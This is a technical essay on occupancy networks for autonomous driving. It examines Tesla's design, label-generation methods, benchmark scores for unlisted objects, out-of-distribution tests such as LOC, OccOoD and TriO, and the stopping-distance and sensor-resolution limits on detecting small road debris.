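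Stephen describes three details that Tesla added at AI Day. The network took in raw sensor data instead of processed images, which helps in poor light because the usual image processing discards some of the range between dark and bright. It used the car's measured movement to align past features. It could also be queried at any point (x, y, z), so its resolution no longer depended entirely on voxel size. McLellan (2022), in *Tesla AI Day 2022*, reports that Tesla trained on 1.4 billion video frames, which took 100,000 hours of processor time. At 36 frames a second, that is about 10,800 hours of video from one camera. McLellan gives these figures for Tesla's driving software in general and does not say how much of the training was for the occupancy network.

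Tesla said many of the improvements would reach test drivers with version 10.69 of its Full Self-Driving Beta, which it began to release in August 2022, according to Tesmanian's *Tesla Found a Solution to General Obstacle Detection*. That month, Elluswamy called occupancy networks "our approach to solve general obstacle detection" in a post quoted by Teslarati (2022). He had said at the workshop that they gave "robust protection against all kinds of obstacles".

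The evidence he presented doesn't fully support that claim. In the videos, the network registered several strange objects, but viewers can't tell how many others it missed or how often it marked empty space as occupied. The only crash figure in his posts was that Autopilot prevented about 40 crashes a day in which drivers pressed the accelerator by mistake. That is a different problem from an unlisted object in the lane, and Tesla did not explain how it calculated the number.

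A year later, Elluswamy (2023), in *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote*, still described occupancy as one of the most important parts of Tesla's software and as robust to errors in the list of classes. But he also said that it represents some things badly, such as smoke and flying paper, which take up space but which a car can drive through. An occupancy map does not record what an obstacle is made of. Tesla was therefore working on a more general network that predicts future camera images. Knowing what an obstacle is would sometimes help a planner decide whether to brake, but a class-agnostic map does not provide this information.

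### Forecast occupancy and planning

A planner needs to know which space is filled now and which will be filled over the next few seconds. *Differentiable Raycasting for Self-supervised Occupancy Forecasting* (Khurana, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to predict this, one based on free space and the other on occupancy. The experiment used lidar and a flat grid with cells 20 centimetres wide, so it tests the general idea rather than a camera network like Tesla's.

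Free space, in this sense, is the area the lidar can see is clear from the car's current position. This area changes when the car moves, even if nothing else does. As a car passes a parked van, for example, the area hidden behind the van swings round. A network that predicts free space therefore has to predict the car's own movement as well. Occupancy does not have this problem, because the van fills the same cells wherever the car is.

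Nobody has a complete record of which cells were really filled, because a lidar measures only the near side of objects. Khurana and colleagues had their network predict which cells would be filled at a later moment, then calculated where each laser beam would stop if the prediction were correct and compared the result with the lidar's actual measurements at that moment. If a beam's path crosses three cells whose predicted probabilities of being filled are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the beam has a 10% chance of stopping in the first, 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% in the second and 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 40.5% in the third, which leaves a 4.5% chance that it passes through all of them. If the real beam stopped in the third cell, training lowers the first two probabilities and raises the third. The training requires only recorded drives, with no human annotation.

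The planner then considers many possible paths, adds up the predicted penalties for the cells along each one, and picks the path with the lowest total. The researchers trained the planner to prefer the path that the human driver had taken and to avoid paths that left the observed free space. They tested it on recordings from the nuScenes and ONCE datasets. A planned path counted as a collision if the car's outline overlapped the labelled box of another object. The table shows the collision rates three seconds ahead, in per cent.

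| Planner | nuScenes | ONCE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitates the human driver only | 1.95 | 2.47 |
| Guided by predicted free space | 1.07 | 1.84 |
| Guided by predicted occupancy | 0.88 | 2.79 |

On nuScenes, planning with occupancy instead of free space reduced collisions by about 17%, or about two per 1,000 planned paths. The occupancy planner also matched the best planner trained on human-labelled objects, which had a collision rate of 0.87%. Unlike the free-space planner, it trained on forecasting and planning together. But a version with joint training and without the simulated laser beams had a collision rate of 1.10%, so the gain seems to come from the occupancy forecast rather than from joint training.

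On ONCE, the result was reversed, and the occupancy planner had about 50% more collisions than the free-space planner. Khurana and colleagues explain that they had not tuned their settings for ONCE and that their planner often passed close to objects, so the car's outline overlapped a box although its centre did not. When they counted only collisions of the centre point, the occupancy planner did slightly better, at 0.74% compared with 0.78%. With far more training data, its collision rate on ONCE fell to 2.47%, still above the free-space planner's 1.84%. The 17% reduction therefore applies to one dataset and does not establish a general advantage of occupancy.

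The design also limits what either result can show about unlisted objects. The researchers only checked the planned paths against recordings, so no car drove them and other road users could not react. The collision count relied on boxes that annotators had drawn around objects on a list, so driving over an unlabelled mattress would not have counted as a collision.

### Other makers, and the position in 2026

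Huawei, which supplies driver assistance to several Chinese carmakers, sells a similar function called General Obstacle Detection. It was part of ADS 2.0, the version of Huawei's driver assistance that went on sale in 2023. Huawei promoted it as a way to recognise obstacles outside the usual classes. Cars with ADS 2.0 had a lidar as well as cameras, so the network could start from measured distances, while Tesla's network had to infer them. Sima and colleagues count Mobileye as another supporter of the approach because of its VIDAR software.

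Shi and colleagues write that driving systems usually treat occupancy as a fallback, which suggests that the object detector still handles ordinary traffic and the occupancy network covers what the detector misses. This arrangement adds protection only if the planner acts on the occupancy map when the detector finds nothing.

Tesla has since moved further from the classic chain. In early 2026, Elluswamy described Full Self-Driving as an end-to-end driving network that uses only cameras, and said that engineers could probe it for its three-dimensional understanding of a scene. What they extract could include an occupancy map. His description doesn't make clear whether the car's path still depends on an explicit occupancy map, as it did in the 2022 design, or whether the map is mainly a tool for training and inspection.

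Learning to predict occupancy is useful in training even if the finished car never produces an occupancy map. Shi and colleagues describe several networks that did better at detecting objects, tracking them and planning after first learning to predict which space is filled. Without a map, the benefit for objects outside the detector's classes is harder to check, because there may be no separate output that shows whether the network registered the obstacle.

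Researchers are still working on the basic design. *Dr.Occ* (2026) uses estimated depth to predict occupancy from cameras around the car, and *OPUS-V2* (2026) seeks a compromise between sparse points and dense voxels. Moving a network from one car to another is also difficult. *UniOcc* (2025) reports that most occupancy methods work with only one dataset, and that a network trained on nuScenes often cannot run directly on Waymo data because the sensors, data formats and labels differ. A learned network may need new training data when the sensor changes, whereas the sonar grid needed only a new rule for turning readings into probabilities.

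## Whether learned occupancy is independent of classes

An occupancy network can depend on object classes even if its output map records only filled and empty space, because it learns to produce the map from labelled examples, and those labels can depend on a class list. This casts doubt on an argument often made for occupancy networks, that they don't depend on classes because their output names none, and will therefore register any solid object.

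A planner also has to distinguish filled space the car can drive on from filled space that blocks its path. The road is solid, so an occupancy map marks it as filled, and a car that avoided all filled space could not move. Sykora and colleagues give the examples of a drivable slope and a child sitting in the street. The main public benchmarks make this distinction by including "road" or "drivable surface" among their classes.

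### Labels from human annotations

Labeling hundreds of thousands of voxels per scene by hand is impractical. *Vision-based 3D occupancy prediction in autonomous driving* (2024) explains that researchers usually take lidar points that annotators have already classified, sort them into voxels, and assign each voxel the most common class among its points. Shi and colleagues add that the labels generally also rely on the boxes annotators drew around foreground objects such as cars.

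Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Occ3D*, built two benchmarks this way, from the nuScenes and Waymo driving datasets, and researchers were still using both in 2026. Their software works in six steps:

1. It separates moving objects from the static scene.
2. It merges the lidar scans of a whole recording. Static points stay where they are, and points inside the box of a moving car travel with the box.
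3. It gives each point in an unlabelled scan the majority class of its nearest labelled neighbours. Waymo's annotators labelled only two of the ten scans recorded each second.
4. It fits surfaces to the points to fill holes.
5. It traces the laser beams. A voxel that reflected a beam is occupied, a voxel that a beam crossed is free, and the rest are unobserved.
6. It compares the result with segmented camera images and clears voxels that stick out beyond an object's outline.

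For a stationary object, the shape comes from the lidar, and annotators supply only the class name. A rubbish bin that matches no listed class still fills its voxels, under the label "general object". To that extent, the occupancy labels are independent of the class list.

Moving objects are different because the second step needs a box. Tian and colleagues give the example of a running animal that nobody has boxed. Its points from successive scans end up in different places, so the animal becomes a blur in the labels. Shi and colleagues describe the same fault in an older type of occupancy label, where moving cars leave long tubes of filled space behind them.

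The vote can label low objects as road. If a voxel 40 centimetres high contains 12 points from the road and 5 from a plank, it is labelled road. It is still filled, but a planner would treat it as a surface to drive on. The last step can also remove a small object, because the software clears the object's voxels if the segmented image labels its pixels as road.

The network's output also depends on classes. *CGOcc* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, with 17 classes for occupied voxels and one for free space. Suppose such a network gives a voxel on an overturned truck a probability of 0.30 for free space, 0.20 for truck, 0.15 for trailer, 0.15 for general object and 0.20 for all other classes combined. The probability that the voxel is occupied is 0.70, but free space has the highest single score, so a program that picks the top class reports the voxel as empty. The closed-set detector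 in the earlier example discarded the truck for the same reason. *LOC* (Gao, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) shows a closed-set occupancy network assigning an unknown object's voxels to a known class or to free space.

Engineers could add up the occupied classes or train the network on "filled" and "free" alone. Gao and colleagues observed that their network handled unknown objects better after training on many classes than after training on those two labels. Learning to tell trucks from walls may make a network pick up details of shape that it would otherwise miss. If so, class labels can help a network detect objects that belong to none of the classes.

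### Labels from laser beams

A second method uses no annotators at all. Like the sonar grid, it treats the space that a pulse crossed as empty and the place that reflected it as filled. In 2024, Agro, Sykora and colleagues, in *UnO*, turned this into training labels for a network that predicts occupancy now and over the next three seconds. If the sensor is at s and the pulse is reflected at p, the two labelled stretches are:

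free: s + r (p − s), for 0 < r < 1

filled: p + r (p − s) / |p − s|, for 0 ≤ r ≤ δ

The length δ is 0.1 metres. A pulse that hits a mattress 30 metres away therefore labels the first 30 metres as free and the next 0.1 metres as filled, and leaves everything further back unlabelled. Agro and colleagues kept δ small because a longer stretch would make thin objects seem thicker than they are, and labels from beams at different angles would conflict.

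In this example, the free stretch is 300 times as long as the filled one, so points drawn evenly along the beam would almost all be free. The researchers instead drew 900,000 free points and 900,000 filled points per training sample. They then adapted the network to predict vehicles, using 100 labelled frames. Its average precision was 52.3% with the balanced points and 43.6% without them.

As with StixelNet, the labels involve no class list, but they omit surfaces that send back no light and anything hidden behind another object.

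Agro and colleagues tested UnO on 23 types of object, including wheelchairs, pushchairs and dogs, none of which had been labelled in training. They set each method's threshold so that 70% of the space it marked as occupied was correct, then measured recall. UnO had higher recall than an earlier lidar network in almost every category, including many of the rarest. This is good evidence that a network can learn to detect objects without class labels. But the scoring relied on annotators' boxes and counted all visible space outside them as empty, so correctly marking an unlabelled mattress as occupied space would have counted as an error. UnO also uses lidar data when it runs, which makes its task much easier than a camera network's.

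### Labels from camera images

A third method needs neither annotators nor lidar. The network predicts which space is filled, and software calculates what a camera in a second position should see if the prediction is right, then compares this with the picture the camera took. If the network puts a box at 20 metres when it is at 30, the calculated picture shows the box in the wrong place, and training corrects the error.

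The comparison works poorly on plain surfaces. Moving a uniform white patch a little to one side hardly changes the picture, so a wrong distance for the roof of a white truck may add very little to the network's training loss. Moving objects also make the comparison less reliable, because they change position between the two pictures.

Gao and colleagues list results for SelfOcc, a camera network trained by reconstruction. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the voxels predicted for a class with the voxels labelled as that class:

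IoU = correct voxels / (correct + wrongly added + missed voxels)

SelfOcc scored 9.8% for cars, compared with 44.5% for BEVDet, a network trained on full occupancy labels. SelfOcc scored zero for nine of the named classes and for "others", the class for objects that fit none of them. A zero can mean that the network filled the right voxels but assigned them the wrong class. The low score for cars is harder to explain this way, since cars are the most familiar obstacle on the road.

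Sykora and colleagues point out that many reconstruction methods also take class names from a text-prompted vision model. The names then depend on a list of prompts, and the network can miss the same objects that model misses.

### How a camera network can still miss an unfamiliar object

A camera network trained on labels without class names still depends on the objects in its training data. Comparing views from different positions works for any object with visible texture, but the network also infers distance from appearance. It may have learned that a patch with tail lights and a number plate is usually the back of a car, and that a car's size in the image usually indicates its distance.

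Training rewards correct answers on the recorded drives. Appearance is often enough to identify the space filled by cars, walls and trees, so the network does not have to rely on comparing views. For a shape or texture that was not in the recordings, the learned cues may be missing or misleading. Like a road segmenter, the network may then mistake a grey mattress for worn tarmac and mark the space above the road as empty.

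Even if the recordings contain a few such objects, those objects have little influence on training. A refrigerator lying in the lane fills about 16 of the volume's 640,000 voxels, each 40 centimetres across. If every voxel counts equally, missing the entire refrigerator is an error in one voxel out of 40,000. Tian and colleagues gave each class its own weight in training, which can counteract this kind of imbalance but requires class labels. The labels "filled" and "free" alone do not distinguish the refrigerator's voxels from those of a wall.

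An occupancy network should have a better chance of detecting the overturned trucks in Taiwan and Fontana than a mattress. The side of a truck 12 metres long and 2.4 metres high covers about 180 voxels, which gives the network many more points to compare between views. This prediction still needs testing on objects absent from the training data.

With lidar, which measures positions directly, much less depends on familiarity.

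### Scores for objects without a class of their own

Both Occ3D benchmarks have a catch-all class, "others" in the nuScenes version and "general objects" in the Waymo version. The table compares IoU scores (in per cent) for this class with those for cars or vehicles. Tian and colleagues introduced the CTF-Occ network with the benchmarks. The last two rows come from a comparison in *FDR-Occ* (2026).

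| Benchmark | Network | Catch-all class | Cars or vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes, 2023 | TPVFormer | 7.22 | 45.90 |
| nuScenes, 2023 | CTF-Occ | 8.09 | 42.24 |
| Waymo, 2023 | CTF-Occ | 6.26 | 28.09 |
| Waymo, 2026 comparison | BEVFormer (a variant) | 7.50 | 34.54 |
| Waymo, 2026 comparison | ALOcc-3D | 6.51 | 39.61 |

Every network scored at least four times as high for cars or vehicles as for the catch-all class. In the 2026 comparison, ALOcc-3D scored five points higher than the older BEVFormer on vehicles but one point lower on general objects. Scores from 2023 and 2026 are not strictly comparable, since BEVFormer scored only 3.48% for general objects and 17.18% for vehicles when Tian and colleagues tested it in 2023.

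Average scores have risen much faster. On Waymo, CTF-Occ averaged 18.73% across the classes in 2023, and *FDR-Occ* now reports a new best of 31.25%, up from ALOcc-3D's 30.03%. On nuScenes, CTF-Occ averaged 28.53%, and *DualPathOcc* (2026) cites 45.02% for ProtoOcc, a network that also uses past frames. DualPathOcc's own network, using a single frame, beats ProtoOcc on 11 of the 17 classes, but not on "others".

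Small size explains some of the gap, because a one-voxel error lowers a small object's score proportionally more. But it can't explain all of it, since CTF-Occ scored 21.05% for traffic cones on nuScenes, well over twice its score for "others". A mixed class is also hard to learn because its members have little in common, but on Waymo, motorcycles had their own class and still scored only 0.65%.

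These figures do not show how many unlisted objects the networks missed, because a low score combines missed objects with mislabelled ones. If a network fills a rubbish bin's voxels but labels them "vehicle", it gets no credit for general objects, though a planner could still stop the car. The catch-all class also appears in the training labels, so the test covers rare and varied objects, many of which the network may have been trained on.

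*CGOcc* describes a measure that ignores class labels, class-agnostic IoU, which merges all 17 occupied classes into one before scoring. Road, buildings and vegetation dominate that merged class. If a scene has 20,000 visible filled voxels, missing the refrigerator's 16 voxels lowers the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A more useful test would take only the voxels of unlisted objects and count how many the network marks as filled, whatever class it assigns them.

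### Tests with withheld and artificial objects

LOC, published in October 2025, creates unknown objects by withholding classes that nuScenes already has. In one test, Gao and colleagues removed barriers, buses and trucks from training, along with "others", and then checked whether the network recognised them as unknown. Their system adds a second output that compares each filled voxel with text descriptions of the known classes. It averages the highest class probability from each output:

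S = ½ (highest occupancy probability + highest text probability)

A voxel with a low S counts as unknown. At the threshold that caught 95% of unknown voxels, the best version of LOC also flagged 70.61% of known ones, compared with 85.38% when using the ordinary network's highest probability alone. When the withheld classes were "others" and construction vehicles, these rates were 63.83% and 81.31%. In that test, LOC also scored 80.42% on a second measure, which is labelled precision-recall area in the study's tables and AUROC in its text.

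LOC is better than a simple threshold but raises many false alarms. Trucks and buses withheld from training are also a fairly easy test of detecting unknown objects, because they share wheels, windows and flat sides with the cars that remain. The scores measure how well the network applies the label "unknown", which matters less to a planner than whether it marked the truck's voxels as occupied.

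Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, tested their system on artificial objects instead. The system, OccOoD, adds an anomaly score to a camera-based occupancy network. They used an image generator to add unexpected objects, such as animals and furniture, to street photographs from the KITTI dataset. Another model estimated each object's depth, and software matched this estimate to real lidar distances and converted the object into voxels. Three people reviewed over 30,000 pictures and discarded the implausible ones, which left 500 for testing.

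On these pictures, OccOoD had an AUROC of 65.50%, where guessing gives 50%. The area under its precision-recall curve was 31.83% when an alarm within 1.2 metres of the object counted as correct, and 17.15% at 0.8 metres. An error of 1.2 metres could be acceptable for a planner that only has to brake, but not for one that has to steer past an object in a lane about 3.5 metres wide. On a second set of artificial scenes, OccOoD's AUROC was 47.90%, slightly worse than guessing.

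The researchers also converted two recordings of real objects from STU, the lidar dataset with objects placed on roads. AUROC was almost unchanged at 65.37%, but the precision-recall area within 1.2 metres fell to 11.39%. The two precision-recall figures are not strictly comparable, because precision depends on how much of a scene is anomalous. Still, the drop is a reason not to assume that the result on painted objects will hold for real ones.

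OccOoD gives every voxel that the network predicts as empty the lowest possible anomaly score. This cuts false alarms, but the system cannot flag an object if the network predicts all of its voxels as empty. When Zhang and colleagues scored the empty voxels too, AUROC on the first set rose to 76.59% and the area under the precision-recall curve fell to 14.86%. On the second set, both measures fell.

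In a street scene the researchers recorded, the occupancy network labelled a box on the road as a motorcycle, but the anomaly score correctly flagged the box. Zhang and colleagues found that another network, CGFormer, often classified animals and rubbish bags as "bicycle" or "motorcycle" with high confidence.

In *ProOOD*, a follow-up, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (April 2026) argue that this happens because networks have too few examples of rare classes to model them well, so unfamiliar objects end up in those classes. In one picture, a network labelled some clothing as a bicyclist. For each class, ProOOD keeps a prototype, which is a running average of the features of that class's voxels. New voxels that match none of the prototypes well get a high anomaly score. This method raised the area under the precision-recall curve on the same painted KITTI objects by 19.34 percentage points over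 the baseline.

The method depends more on classes than the network it improves does. It uses the class prototypes to fill in hidden parts of the scene, so the unseen side of an object outside the listed classes gets features blended from those classes. Better knowledge of the listed classes is useful because it makes unfamiliar objects easier to flag, but it does not make the occupancy map independent of classes.

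### TriO's labels from surface geometry

TriO, published in September 2026 by Sykora and colleagues at Waabi, a company that develops self-driving trucks, comes closest to a direct test on real objects. The network can take in camera, lidar and radar data. It uses laser beams to learn which space is filled, as UnO does, and radar speed measurements to learn how things move. A separate output gives the probability that a filled point is an obstacle rather than ground, and its training labels come from geometry.

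For the camera images, an existing model called Metric3Dv2 estimates the distance of every pixel and the direction in which the surface there faces, known as the surface normal. Ground faces upwards, and its normals change smoothly from pixel to pixel. The software turns each condition into a probability and multiplies them:

p(ground) = p(faces up) × p(smooth)

p(obstacle) = 1 − p(ground)

With the published settings, the software gives a level, smooth road a probability of about 0.95 of being ground. A surface tilted by 32 degrees scores about 0.5 for facing up, and the upright side of a box scores zero, which makes it an obstacle. Because a car's roof is also flat and smooth, the software fits a plane through the likely ground and gives little weight to level surfaces far above it.

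For the lidar data, the software divides the surroundings into patches, fits a plane to the ground in each one and measures each point's height above it. A point 10 centimetres above the plane has about a 10% probability of being an obstacle, rising to 49% at 20 centimetres and 88% at 30 centimetres. The lidar label applies unless it is doubtful and the image label is more certain. Lidar labels are most doubtful for points around 20 centimetres high, so the image label can decide cases that a simple height threshold would decide almost arbitrarily.

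Nobody names an object at any stage, but people did contribute indirectly. Some of the datasets used to train Metric3Dv2 involved manual work, such as aligning computer models of objects with real scenes. Sykora and colleagues acknowledge this and call only their own training process unsupervised.

These labels replace the class list with the assumption that anything steep or raised is an obstacle and anything level and low is ground. This assumption works very well for an overturned truck but, like the older height tests, would count fresh concrete as road.

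### TriO's test on real obstacles

Sykora and colleagues trained TriO on Argoverse 2, a dataset of driving in six US cities, and tested it on STU without further training. They note that STU covers suburban and country roads and uses different sensors, so the test involved new surroundings as well as new objects. The paper's main text gives 22 STU recordings, but its supplement lists 21, of which 2 are ordinary drives and 19 contain unexpected obstacles.

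The table shows average precision and recall, in per cent, for several combinations of network and obstacle labels. TriO used a lidar and a camera in this test, with no radar. DIO and UnO are earlier Waabi networks that use only lidar.

| Network | Source of obstacle labels | Average precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriO | Image and lidar geometry combined | 81.6 | 71.3 |
| TriO | Lidar ground fitting only | 74.8 | 59.5 |
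| TriO | Image depth and normals only | 57.1 | 59.9 |
| TriO | Text-prompted models OWLv2 and SAM | 72.3 | 68.8 |
| TriO | Text-prompted models Grounding DINO and SAM | 50.1 | 54.8 |
| DIO | Image and lidar geometry combined | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| UnO | Image and lidar geometry combined | 23.1 | 25.5 |

The combined geometric labels gave the best result. Compared with the better set of text-prompted labels, they raised average precision by 9.3 points but recall by only 2.5. Most of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. The study's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, imply that about 85% of the points flagged after training on the combined labels were real obstacles, compared with about 71% after training on the text-prompted labels.

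That small difference in recall counts against the view that class-free labels are what matters. The text prompts were lists of ordinary words such as "car", "fence" and "traffic cone", yet a network trained on the resulting labels still found 68.8% of the points on unexpected objects, so it seems to have learned something general about what sticks up from a road. But when the text-prompted models were applied directly to STU, none of them found more than 59.5% of the obstacle points, even with the exact names of the objects in the prompt, while the geometric labelling software found 79.9%.

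UnO missed about three-quarters of the obstacle points, even with the same class-free labels as the best version of TriO. This also suggests that labels without classes are not enough if the network cannot use them well. The form of the labels mattered too, since TriO's recall fell to 64.5% when the researchers rounded the geometric probabilities to "obstacle" or "ground".

The row for image-only labels is the most relevant to cars without lidar. Geometry taken from camera images alone gave an average precision of 57.1%, compared with 72.3% from OWLv2 and SAM. TriO still received lidar data as input in that version, so it did not test a camera-only system. The study therefore supports class-free labels from lidar and cameras together, but gives much less support to the idea that cameras alone can do the same.

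The test design makes the main figures look better than they would on the road. The obstacle recordings have no ground labels, so the researchers took all the ground points from the two ordinary drives and all the obstacle points from the obstacle recordings. False alarms on the road around the obstacles did not count, nor did mistakes about buildings or parked cars. The average precision of 81.6% is not comparable with the 61.31% that Neural Distribution Prior achieved on STU's hidden test set, where the method had to distinguish anomalous points from everything else in the scan.

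The researchers also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on these same recordings, whereas a carmaker would have to set it beforehand. They queried the network only at points where the lidar had received a reflection. The test therefore measures how well TriO separates obstacles from ground once a sensor has found a surface, which is easier than detecting the surface from images.

Even so, TriO missed 28.7% of the labelled obstacle points. Recall over points does not measure how many whole objects TriO missed. It may have found most of the points on every object, in which case a planner could still react to all of them, or it may have missed some objects completely.

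In the published examples from Argoverse 2, TriO marked a fallen traffic cone, an open car door and an excavator as obstacles, and it also coped with speed bumps and hilly roads. On STU, it labelled what appear to be foam pool noodles as ground. Driving over them would probably do little harm because they are soft, but geometry alone cannot distinguish them from steel pipes of the same size. TriO also made the opposite mistake on Argoverse 2, marking falling snow and a vehicle's exhaust as obstacles.

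## Small debris: size, distance and speed

A network with no class list can still miss an object if the sensors pick up too little of it. An overturned truck is tall enough to show up clearly at highway distances, but a plank, a strip of tyre or a metal ramp may be only 15 centimetres high. At 75 mph, a car must detect such an object from nearly 100 metres away to stop in time. At that distance, the object covers about three rows of pixels and may fall between two lidar beams.

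### Distance needed to stop or steer

A car covers some distance before its brakes act and more while it slows down:

d = vt + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the delay between detection and braking, and a is the deceleration. Take a speed of 75 mph (33.5 m/s), roughly that of a Tesla that hit a metal ramp in 2025. With a delay of half a second and firm braking at 7 m/s², the car needs this much room:

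d = 33.5 × 0.5 + 33.5² / (2 × 7) ≈ 17 + 80 = 97 metres

These assumptions are fairly favourable. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs about 157 metres to stop. Every extra tenth of a second of delay before braking, for example while a tracker waits for another image, adds more than 3 metres. Heavy trucks need more room than cars. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) gives the stopping distance of a fully loaded truck at 120 km/h as 150 to 200 metres or more.

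Some researchers ask for much longer ranges. *AevaScenes* (2026), a lidar dataset, calls for obstacle detection at 400 metres at 60 mph, which gives about 15 seconds of warning. That range is well beyond the 65-metre stopping distance the formula gives for that speed.

Late detection still reduces the impact speed, though not by much. If the car travelling at 75 mph detects the ramp at 50 metres, it is still going about 57 mph when it reaches the ramp.

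Steering round the object takes less distance at this speed. Suppose the car has to move 1.5 metres to one side and can accelerate sideways at 3 m/s². It speeds up sideways for the first half of the shift and slows its sideways movement for the second half:

T = 2 √(1.5 / 3) ≈ 1.4 seconds

With the half-second delay, the car travels about 64 metres in that time. A real car needs slightly more distance because the sideways force takes a moment to build up. The next lane also has to be free, and swerving is dangerous, as the AAA Foundation's figures on debris deaths show. Below about 71 km/h, braking takes less distance than steering under the same assumptions.

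### Pixels and lidar beams

The number of pixel rows an object covers is its height times the camera's focal length in pixels, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object 15 centimetres high at 97 metres covers 2,000 × 0.15 / 97, or about 3 rows.

A sharper camera helps only if the network uses the full image. The cameras in TruckDrive record 8 megapixels, and *Telescope* (Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the dataset's focal length as 3,304 pixels, so the same object would cover about 5 rows. But Ghilotti and colleagues report that limited computing power forces camera-based networks to shrink these images threefold, which leaves fewer than 2 rows.

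Lidar has wider gaps between measurements. The lidar that Nekrasov and colleagues used for STU spreads 128 beams over 45 degrees, so neighbouring beams are about 0.35 degrees apart, or about 59 centimetres at a distance of 97 metres. An object 15 centimetres high fits between them, and a beam would hit it in only about one scan in four.

The table shows how these limits change with distance for an object of that height. The speeds assume the same delay and braking as before.

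| Distance | Highest speed from which the car can stop | Pixel rows (focal length 2,000) | Gap between lidar beams | Chance that a scan hits the object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 m | 56 km/h | 12 | 15 cm | 98% |
| 50 m | 83 km/h | 6 | 31 cm | 49% |
| 64 m | 96 km/h | 5 | 39 cm | 38% |
| 97 m | 121 km/h | 3 | 59 cm | 25% |
| 150 m | 153 km/h | 2 | 92 cm | 16% |

Passing a test limited to 50 metres, such as STU, shows only that a system can detect an obstacle in time to stop from at most about 83 km/h.

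A single hit is also weak evidence. If the lidar takes 2,048 measurements per turn, an object 50 centimetres wide at 97 metres returns one or two points, fewer than the five an object needs to be scored in STU. The beams shift as the car moves, so several scans will probably hit the object during the approach. Software that adds up evidence over time, as the sonar grid did, could combine these hits.

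A lidar with a longer range does not necessarily have more closely spaced lines. The long-range units in TruckDrive measure up to 400 metres but have about 100 lines over 30 degrees, or one every 0.3 degrees on average. At 97 metres, that leaves gaps of about 51 centimetres. The truck carries seven of these units, so their lines may fill some of each other's gaps.

### Imaging radar

Imaging radar, also called 4D radar, measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. Driving Vision News lists one from Arbe Robotics with a range of up to 300 metres and a beam 1.25 degrees wide and 1.5 degrees high. At 97 metres, that beam covers an area about 2.1 metres wide and 2.5 metres high.

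A steel ramp much smaller than that can still return a strong echo, so the radar may well detect it. Telling the ramp apart from a metal drain cover level with the road is harder. Speed does not help, because a stationary ramp approaches the car as fast as the road around it does. The review *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the returns as sparse and uneven, and notes that stray reflections can produce false echoes or make real ones disappear.

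### Voxels larger than the object

Voxels in occupancy networks are often 40 to 50 centimetres across, so an object 15 centimetres high takes up 30 to 38% of a voxel's height. Whether the network registers the object depends partly on where the road surface lies in the grid. If the surface is 10 centimetres below the top of a voxel, the object sticks out 5 centimetres into the voxel above, which the network may mark as filled. If the surface is 30 centimetres below the top, the whole object stays inside a voxel that already contains road.

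Shi and colleagues give the usual limit of a grid as 40 to 70 metres, well short of 97 metres. A grid that reached 100 metres in every direction with 40-centimetre voxels would have 4 million of them, over six times the 640,000 in the earlier example. With 10-centimetre voxels, it would have 256 million.

Engineers can instead make the cells larger, which loses small objects. Ghilotti and colleagues extended UniAD, an end-to-end driving network, to an area 250 metres square. To stay within memory limits, they kept a flat grid of 200 by 200 cells, so each cell was 1.25 metres wide. They report that such coarse grids erase small debris and fallen cargo.

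Even a network that software can query at any point in space, such as TriO or Tesla's 2022 design, has to infer the object from the same few pixels or lidar points.

### Small obstacles in the Lost and Found tests

The *Lost and Found* dataset (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) still has some of the most detailed measurements for small objects. Its images come from two cameras 21 centimetres apart, with a focal length of 2,300 pixels. The paper's stereo method detected obstacles 5 centimetres high at 20 metres, where they cover about 6 rows of pixels. At 97 metres, an object would have to be about 24 centimetres high to cover as many rows.

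Stereo software also has to distinguish the object's distance from that of the road behind it. For a camera 1.2 metres above the road, a 15-centimetre object at 97 metres has a disparity of about 5.0 pixels, and the road visible just over its top has a disparity of about 4.4. The software therefore has to detect a difference of 0.6 pixels from only three or four rows of pixels.

Ramos and colleagues combined this method with a neural network and measured how detection changed with size and distance. The stereo method alone found more than 90% of obstacles over 20 pixels high. An object 15 centimetres high reaches that size only within about 17 metres. The combined system found over 90% of obstacles up to 50 metres away but 82.8% over the full range of 5 to 110 metres, so its detection rate must have been lower beyond 50 metres.

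The neural network sometimes detected obstacles from far fewer pixels. In one scene it detected two obstacles 5 centimetres high at 42 metres, where each covered fewer than 3 rows of pixels. A 15-centimetre object at 97 metres would appear slightly larger in the same camera's images, so detecting it is possible in principle.

The scoring was lenient, however, because an object counted as found if a single stixel matched it. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that this gives an approximate upper bound. They also report about one false alarm every 2 kilometres in ordinary driving, or about one a minute at 120 km/h.

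### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Nekrasov and colleagues calculated average precision separately for each 10-metre distance band in STU. Their best baseline, the ensemble of three networks, scored 8.49% between 10 and 20 metres, 3.42% between 20 and 30, 0.38% between 30 and 40, and 0.03% between 40 and 50. Anomalous points make up about 0.03% of the dataset, so the last score may be no better than chance, depending on their share of the points in that band. The ensemble also scored higher on recordings with large objects, averaging 14.35%, than on those with small ones, where it averaged 2.50%.

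These are baselines from 2025, and the newer Neural Distribution Prior probably scores higher at 40 to 50 metres as well.

Cheap stereo cameras have a much shorter range. *Depth and Image Fusion for Road Obstacle Detection Using Stereo Camera* (2025) describes a system built from off-the-shelf cameras. It detects road obstacles only within 10 to 15 metres, because the distance between the two lenses is fixed. A car that detected an object at 15 metres could stop in time only if it were travelling at about 41 km/h or less. Single-camera detection also gets worse with distance. On railway images in *SynRailObs* (2025), four detectors had average precisions of 69% to 74% for obstacles within 15 metres, and 42% to 48% at 60 to 75 metres.

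TruckDrive covers highway distances. Ghilotti and colleagues trained several three-dimensional detectors on it and measured their average precision, in per cent, over all classes together:

| Network | Sensors | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far3D | Cameras | 35.54 | 11.07 | 0.33 |
| TransFusion-L | Lidar | 30.12 | 22.25 | 22.25 |
| BEVFusion | Cameras and lidar | 32.32 | 22.77 | 22.69 |

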